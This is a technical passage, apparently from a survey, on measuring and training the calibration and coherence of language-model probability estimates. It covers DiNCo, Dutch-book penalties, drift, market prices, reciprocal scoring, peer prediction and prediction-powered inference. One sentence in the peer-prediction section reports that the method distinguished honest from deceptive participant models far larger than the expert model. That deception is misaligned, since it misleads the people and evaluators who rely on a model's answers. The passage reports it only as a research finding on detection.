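where c₀ is the confidence in the model's answer, cᵢ is the confidence in alternative i, and wᵢ is a weight. A small separate model sets the weights, which are low for alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. If the model gives 0.9 to its answer and 0.6 and 0.3 to two genuine rivals, the total is 1.8 and the normalized confidence is 0.5. DiNCo averages this with sampling agreement. If four out of five sampled answers match the original, the final estimate is 0.65.

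The table shows two models' results on factual questions. Unnormalized confidence is the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher for AUROC.

| Model and questions | Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Unnormalized confidence | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
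| | Sampling agreement | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| | Normalized confidence | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| | DiNCo | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Unnormalized confidence | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 |
| | Normalized confidence | 0.164 | 0.222 | 0.729 |
| | DiNCo | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 |

Normalizing does more than reduce general overconfidence. It raised AUROC for both models, which shrinking every estimate by the same factor would not do. The total confidence tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong, so it helps identify wrong answers. This may be why DiNCo succeeded where ArbitrageForecaster didn't. A high total indicates that the estimates are too high and that the model may be guessing, whereas a mismatch between "rain" and "no rain" doesn't show which estimate to trust.

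DiNCo depends on recognizing which answers actually conflict. Without the weights that do this, the calibration error of Qwen's normalized confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358, because different wordings of the same answer counted against each other. The method is also less effective without token probabilities. In that setting, its Brier score for GPT-4.1 was 0.251, about the same as for sampling agreement, and its AUROC was only 0.605. DiNCo can't correct a model that gives 0.95 to a myth and 0 to every alternative, because the total is below 1 and normalizing changes nothing.

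### Training against Dutch books

A developer can also change the model itself. Matta and colleagues trained models with Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalizes a model when its estimates allow a Dutch book. The training used four templates for related questions. It produced more coherent estimates than fine-tuning with labels on the Brier score did, both on questions like those in training and on different ones.

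Matta and colleagues conclude that training against violations of the probability axioms is more effective than fitting labels alone. But that comparison measures coherence, which their method targets directly and Brier-score training does not. It doesn't show that the resulting estimates are closer to the truth.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured both coherence and accuracy. Dragonevskiy trained some copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, only on true and false facts. Other copies were also penalized for Dutch-book profit on two rules: negation, and agreement between two formats of the same question. In a second experiment, the penalized copies were also trained to minimize the squared error of their estimates on statements known to be true or false, an extra term that Dragonevskiy calls an anchor.

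In the table, negation profit is half the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the estimates for a statement and its negation. To answer a chain question, the model must combine comparisons such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C".

| Training | Runs | Median negation profit | Facts correct | Chain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.237 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
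| Facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

Without the anchor, the penalty almost eliminated violations of the negation rule, but two of the four runs did no better than chance on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found that in failed runs the model either gave about 0.5 to everything or gave extreme estimates that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

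Penalizing incoherence can make a model's estimates less accurate. The dominance theorem guarantees only that some nearby coherent estimates are better, but the penalty is zero for all coherent estimates, including distant ones. A model that gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain can avoid the penalty by moving to 0.5 and 0.5 or to 0.01 and 0.99. If it rains, the first change lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, and the second raises it to 1.96.

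With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The penalty made the model more coherent, but average accuracy was about the same as with facts alone. The anchor explains part of the improvement on negation, since the model can already learn the rule from labels for both a statement and its negation. The anchor alone reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118. Only the penalty improved agreement between formats.

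Dragonevskiy is the sole author, the work has had no outside peer review, and the questions came from a few templates. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, one of four anchored runs still collapsed. Four more runs with different settings did not collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

### Training away drift

Coherence can also mean that a model's estimate doesn't change without a reason. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their previous answers in view. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so its current estimate should equal the average of its future estimates, which is known as the martingale property. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

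Drift also allows a Dutch book made of bets placed at different times. According to *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026), the most a bettor can be sure to extract is a share D/(1 + D) of the starting wealth, where D is the distance between the current prediction and the average prediction after updating. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 now but will give it 0.5 on average after updating, D is 0.1 and the share is about 9%. A guaranteed profit for the bettor doesn't imply that either prediction is inaccurate.

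Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by training the model, without labels, to make its early predictions match its later ones. They also put sample answers from the model in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama when asked directly and for the trained version when given five sample answers.

| Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, trained | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, trained | Brier score, direct | Brier score, trained |
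|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.563 | 0.512 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.298 | 0.287 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.107 | 0.067 | 0.345 | 0.330 |

The trained model chose the right answer about as often as before, and its probabilities were better. But less drift didn't always mean better calibration. With one sample answer instead of five, the trained model's calibration error on AI2-ARC was 0.194, higher than asking directly gave. On TinyMMLU, an untrained model given five sample answers had a calibration error of 0.128, lower than the trained model's 0.157. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift makes a model internally consistent but doesn't ensure good calibration. They also warn that their method stabilizes a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

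### Training on outcomes

Training a model on real outcomes can improve its coherence as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions, requiring it to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

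The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. If the model gave its answer a probability q of being right, this score was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration. Rewarding only the Brier score discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, probably because it could guarantee a score of 0 by setting q to 0.

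The reward didn't include a term for coherence, but Chandak and colleagues found large improvements in the model's results on the long-range consistency benchmark described earlier, including fewer arbitrage violations.

Training on outcomes won't always have this effect, because a training step can improve accuracy while making coherence worse. The true probabilities are coherent, so a model that learned them perfectly would be too. But suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8, and a model moves from 0.5 for both rain and no rain to 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Both estimates are now closer to the truth, but they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

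### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models directly for consistency, because ordinary training scores each answer separately. They argue that recognizing a contradiction is usually easier than writing the correct answer, so a language model can do much of the checking. They hope that training on some kinds of consistency will generalize to others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

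They concede that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with useless answers. For example, it could become so cautious that it never says anything definite enough to contradict. They therefore propose combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterwards while limiting how far the model can move from its previous behaviour. One version maximizes

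ordinary objective + λ × consistency,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. If λ is too small, the model can ignore contradictions, and if it is too large, the model may give up useful answers to avoid them. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcing consistency could make a model too rigid on tasks where the context should affect the answer.

Andrews likewise proposes Dutch-book penalties as a supplement to other training signals. Training also needs an outside objective because coherence rules out contradictory sets of estimates but does not favour the true set among the consistent ones. Dragonevskiy's anchor used labels to provide information about which estimates were true. Limiting how far training can change a model is weaker protection because it preserves the model's existing beliefs, including its mistakes.

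### Testing on rules left out of training

Once developers train for coherence, a good coherence score is weaker evidence of accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Among models that weren't trained for coherence, the more coherent ones tend to be more accurate, perhaps because general capability improves both. Training directly for coherence can raise it without raising capability. Ranking Dragonevskiy's first eight trained models by negation profit would have put all the penalized models, including two whose estimates had stopped tracking the truth on chain questions, ahead of the typical facts-only model.

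Paleka and colleagues warn of this danger, and their system illustrates it. The corrected GPT-4o-mini looks like a better forecaster if it is judged only on negation. Tests on the other rules showed that the improvement was narrow, so a developer who trains on some rules should test on others.

A useful test also changes the wording and the questions. Dragonevskiy trained another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, with one phrase for negation and tested it with a different one. With the new phrase, its median profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the penalty. In the anchored Qwen runs, coherence also improved on chains of comparisons, which the penalty didn't cover. The average profit on these was 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 before training and 0.020 after training on facts alone. This somewhat supports the hope that consistency generalizes,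 although in the first experiment the model followed the rule for "and" no better than before training.

The choice of held-out rules matters because a model can pass some of them with uninformative answers. Suppose a developer trains on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, and keeps the consequence rule for testing. A model that answers 0.5 to every question passes all four. It fails the conditional rule, so that would be a better rule to hold out.

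Andrews and Paleka et al. suggest using a second model to look for questions the first will do badly on, so that the checks keep changing. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version in which the second model chose among genuine bets and decoys without being told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, up from about 50%.

Even new consistency rules can't detect when a model's estimates all fit one consistent but false account of the world, so the developer also has to keep some labelled questions out of training.

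## Which evaluation fits which purpose, and how can the two be combined?

The right evaluation depends on the claim it has to support, because different claims need different evidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that a river will flood this year. An insurer may want to know whether 0.3 is right, whether another model would do better, whether a person should check the estimate, or whether 0.3 can be combined with other estimates in a calculation.

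### What each claim needs

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model's estimates are right needs to score them against labels with a proper scoring rule, on questions like those the model will face. A consistency check can disprove the claim, since incoherent estimates can't all be right, but passing the check doesn't prove it.

An evaluator should also score a simple forecast, such as the base rate, on the same questions, because the model's score is hard to interpret alone. Dai and colleagues point out that the average log score combines the model's errors with uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and the same is true of the Brier score. If every event has a true probability of 0.7, the best possible average Brier score is 0.21. If half the events are certain to happen and half are certain not to, the best is 0, and a score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always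 answering 0.5.

To claim that one model is better than another, the evaluator needs both models' answers to the same labelled questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, puts the number of questions needed to tell skill from luck at around 100. By the formula given earlier, 100 questions are enough to detect an error of about 0.18 when the true probability is 0.7, but detecting smaller errors takes more. Coherence has tended to rank models in roughly the same order as accuracy, so it can help the evaluator draw up a shortlist if no candidate was trained for coherence.

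To claim that an answer needs a second look, an evaluator only has to show that flagged answers are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check flags 60 of those and 180 of the correct ones. A person who reviews the 240 flagged answers, 24% of the total, finds 60% of the errors. But three quarters of the flags are false alarms, and the check misses 40 wrong answers. To estimate these rates, the evaluator needs labels for some flagged and some unflagged answers.

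The best signal for flagging answers may differ between models. Sampling agreement performed better than stated confidence in the older tests described earlier. But *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that sampling agreement performed consistently worse than stated confidence in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, although both signals improved with more samples.

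Coherence matters most for the claim that estimates can safely be multiplied and added. If the estimates are incoherent, the result depends on how the user breaks up the problem. Potash considers persistent incoherence the more serious fault because asking again doesn't remove it. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's persistent residual was smaller. It was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval that excluded zero. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM more.

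The evaluator should test the kind of calculation that users will make. When Gemini and Claude Haiku 5.5 diagnosed faults from verbal descriptions, their average residuals were 0.08 and 0.11. On verbal questions about claims with several linked parts, the averages were 0.64 and 0.80.

Coherent estimates can still give a badly wrong product. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a true probability of 0.8, it succeeds with a probability of 0.33. A coherent model that gives each step 0.88 will give the plan 0.53. Verifying the result requires labels for the steps or for the final outcome.

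Conditional estimates can also be misread, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying, and still believe that the requirement itself saves lives. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities uses the estimate of deaths given a requirement, while someone choosing a policy needs an estimate of the requirement's effect. An evaluator who confuses the two will wrongly judge consistent estimates to be incoherent.

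### Market prices

Before outcomes are known, a market price can sometimes take their place. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Andrews and Sarkar note that people routinely read the prices as probabilities, so 70 cents means 0.7.

The evaluator can score an estimate p against the price m by the squared distance (p − m)². Suppose events priced at m happen with frequency m, whatever the model says about them. Then the model's expected Brier score is the average of

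(p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term is the same for every model, so ranking models by distance from the price gives the same order as ranking them by expected Brier score, and chance in individual outcomes doesn't affect the ranking.

The assumption fails if the model has information that the market price doesn't reflect. If the true probability is 0.8 and the price is 0.7, a model that estimates 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.01, while a model that copies the price gets none. Distance from the price therefore can't show that a model is more accurate than the market. A model that can look up prices will also get an excellent score without forecasting anything.

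Some market prices are poor estimates of probability. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. Buyers who give an event a probability of 0.5 would therefore pay only 34 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in ten years if the event happens, unless the market pays interest. In a market with few traders, one person can move the price. And a contract on a global catastrophe is worth little to a buyer who doubts that anyone would be left to pay.

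### Scoring forecasters against one another

For the many questions that have no market, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. An organizer recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into separate groups, and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of the other group. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed does best by working out the most likely answer.

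They tested the incentive in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of an expert panel. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the expert-panel group and −0.34 for the control group. The expert-panel group did about as well as the outcome group on this measure, but slightly worse on a second one that used each person's full range of estimates.

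The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that this was closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring. The participants predicted the answers of a panel of experts, whereas in the full method forecasters predict one another's answers. A second study used two teams that predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, but estimates for policies that were never adopted can't be checked against outcomes.

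Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method can fail. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They might all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The careless answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the serious modelling.

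Forecasters may also copy a bias they expect in the other group, leave out information they think others lack, or agree on answers with a friend. Proposed remedies include anonymous membership and large teams that share information.

Language models can agree because they learned the same misconception from similar training data. Two copies of one model would agree almost perfectly, even when they were wrong. Agreement is strong evidence that the models are right only if their errors are largely independent, and checking that requires labels.

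Peer prediction, a related method, rewards answers that help to predict other answers. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, an "expert" model, which can be small and weak, estimates how likely participant B's answer is before and after reading participant A's. Participant A scores

log P(B's answer given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

A scores log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 if A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 0.1. The idea is that the expert learns something about the world from an informed answer, and so about what others will say.

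Peer prediction with a 7-billion-parameter expert gave larger Llama models higher scores than smaller ones across 85 subjects. It also separated honest from deceptive participants over 100 times the expert's size. A model used as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size.

These scores rank participants but don't measure how accurate any of them is. The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large, diverse groups, but neither covers participants who collude. A shared myth can also score well, because seeing it in one answer can help predict it in the next.

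### Combining a few labels with many checks

An evaluator who can label some of the questions can combine those labels with label-free checks. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this. The labels correct the estimate for bias from prediction errors, and easily obtained predictions for many more questions make it more precise. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming that the predictions are accurate.

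Suppose we want to know a model's average Brier score. We have labels for 200 questions and another 10,000 questions without labels. We also have a formula that predicts the squared error on a question from the incoherence of the model's related answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Average the actual squared errors on the labelled questions. Suppose this gives 0.200.
2. Average the predicted errors on both sets. Suppose they are 0.190 on the labelled questions and 0.200 on the others.
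3. Correct the first average by the difference, multiplied by a factor λ.

Here the labelled questions look slightly easier than the rest, so we raise the estimate. If λ is 0.98, the result is 0.200 + 0.98 × 0.010 ≈ 0.210. If the formula overestimated every error by 0.1, both predicted averages would rise by 0.1 and the correction would stay the same, so the predictions can be biased without biasing the result.

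The factor λ comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. It shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative, leaving the average from the labels alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the variance for the best choice of λ. With n labelled and N unlabelled questions, it simplifies to

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)),

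where σ is the standard deviation of the squared errors and ρ is their correlation with the predictions. If σ is 0.25, the standard error from the 200 labels alone is 0.25/√200 ≈ 0.0177. With a correlation of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.755 and the standard error falls to about 0.0154. We would need about 265 labels to get the same precision without the predictions.

| Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
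|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0177 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 0.0173 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 0.0154 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 0.0108 | 537 |

Using 1,000 unlabelled questions gives most of the gain from using 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the smaller set makes the estimate as precise as 253 labels would. A negation check takes one extra answer per question, so gaining the equivalent of 53 labels takes 1,200 extra answers, and gaining the equivalent of 65 takes 10,200. Whether either is worthwhile depends on the price of a label.

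A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic for forecasts, because their squared error depends partly on luck, which no consistency check can predict. The formula can also include other information that is available before the outcome is known, such as the estimate itself, since an estimate of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while one of 0.99 usually has an error near 0.

Weak predictions can make the result less precise, because λ has to be estimated from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that for data following a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20. Squared errors don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are rough guides. Using the same labels for λ and for the average also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, one can estimate λ on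 half the labels and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The formula that predicts the errors should also be fitted on separate data. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that reusing training data made the intervals too narrow in data on house prices.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled questions come from the same population. Choosing at random which questions to label ensures this, but labelling whichever forecasts resolve first does not. For example, among questions asking whether something will happen by 2028, those settled in 2026 are mostly the ones where it happened. Song and colleagues show that when missing labels depend on the answers themselves, every method they compared is biased, including the simple average of the labelled cases.

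To compare two models, the evaluator applies the procedure to the difference between their squared errors on each question. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on six sets of machine translations. The predictions must now correlate with the difference in squared errors. With many unlabelled questions, the share of labels saved is about the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. In the earlier example of two forecasters who gave 0.7 and 0.6 to events with a true probability of 0.7, the difference varied only by chance, so no prediction could correlate with it and the evaluator would still need all 340 labels.

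### Five common situations

The table suggests a test for each of five situations.

| Situation | Suitable test | What it can't show | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that resolve within months | Proper score on live questions | Skill at longer ranges | Distance from market prices until the outcomes arrive |
| Forecasts decades away | Consistency checks across dates, with scores on earlier milestones | Whether the distant forecasts are right | Reciprocal scoring by people with good track records |
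| Questions with contested answers | Score against many people's answers | Which definition or group is right | Consistency checks that keep to one definition |
| Rare disasters | Consistency checks with a measure that responds to ratios | The true size of a very small risk | Labels for more common events that lead to the disaster |
| Deployed system with few labels | Prediction-powered inference on a random sample | Whether a particular answer is right | The labels alone |

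For distant forecasts, an evaluator can combine coherence checks with scoring against outcomes by using an earlier milestone. Suppose a model gives an event in 2050 a probability of 0.2 and a milestone in 2028 a probability of 0.25. It also estimates the probability of the 2050 event as 0.5 if the milestone is reached and 0.1 if not. These estimates are coherent, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. In 2028 the evaluator can score the milestone forecast. If the milestone has been reached, the model's estimate for 2050 should also have risen to about 0.5, unless other news has affected it. Neither check tests whether 0.5 is accurate. Reciprocal scoring also has limits for distant forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, allow that its gains may be confined to planning one to five years ahead, though they think even those could save many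 lives.

On contested questions, an average can hide disagreement between groups. If 80% of older readers and 40% of younger ones call a remark rude, an estimate of 0.6 matches an equal mix of the two groups but neither group alone. The evaluator should state whose answers count and, where the groups are large enough, score the model against each one separately.

Rare disasters leave too few outcomes to score. To rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent years without the event. Consistency checks can still find large faults. If a model estimates a 0.001 probability of dam failure in each of the next ten years, those estimates imply at most a 0.01 probability of at least one failure in the decade. An estimate of 0.05 for the decade is at least five times too high to fit the yearly estimates.

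A disaster too rare to score can be broken into steps that happen often enough to score, but the probabilities of those steps can't simply be multiplied. If two pumps each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01% of days. But if a power cut often stops both, so that the second fails half the times the first does, both fail together on 0.5% of days, which is 50 times as often.

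For a deployed system, the labelled sample should match what users ask. If legal questions make up 20% of the test set but 60% of real use, the evaluator can give each legal question a weight of 3 and every other question a weight of 0.5. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on legal questions in the test set and in real use. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a version of prediction-powered inference that uses such weights. Their experiments tested the method for a different purpose, estimating a model's accuracy separately for each subject or level of difficulty.

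Weighting also lets an evaluator concentrate on the answers that a consistency check flags. If the evaluator labels every flagged answer and a random tenth of the others, and counts each answer in that tenth ten times, the average is still representative. Labelling only the flagged answers would make the system look worse than it is.

### What to report

Readers can judge a coherence score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. Besides the model version and the elicitation method, a report should state:

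- The events asked about, how the evaluator chose them, and whether each question had a separate session. Adding events can raise the arbitrage profit even if the model hasn't changed.
- The exact wordings, including any role or background information in the prompt, since even an irrelevant remark can change the score.
- An estimate of the noise, with rewording noise and persistent incoherence given separately, and confidence intervals that allow for related questions. Andrews and Sarkar calculated theirs by resampling whole dates, because they had tested two stocks on each date.
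- The measure of incoherence, including how it limits the bets, any threshold for failure, and how it treats estimates of 0 and 1. The score of a forecaster who always answers 0.5 is a useful comparison.
- The labelled subset, including its size, how the evaluator selected it, and who or what supplied the labels. If the evaluator combined labels with label-free predictions, the report should give the correlation between the predictions and the actual errors, along with the result from the labels alone.
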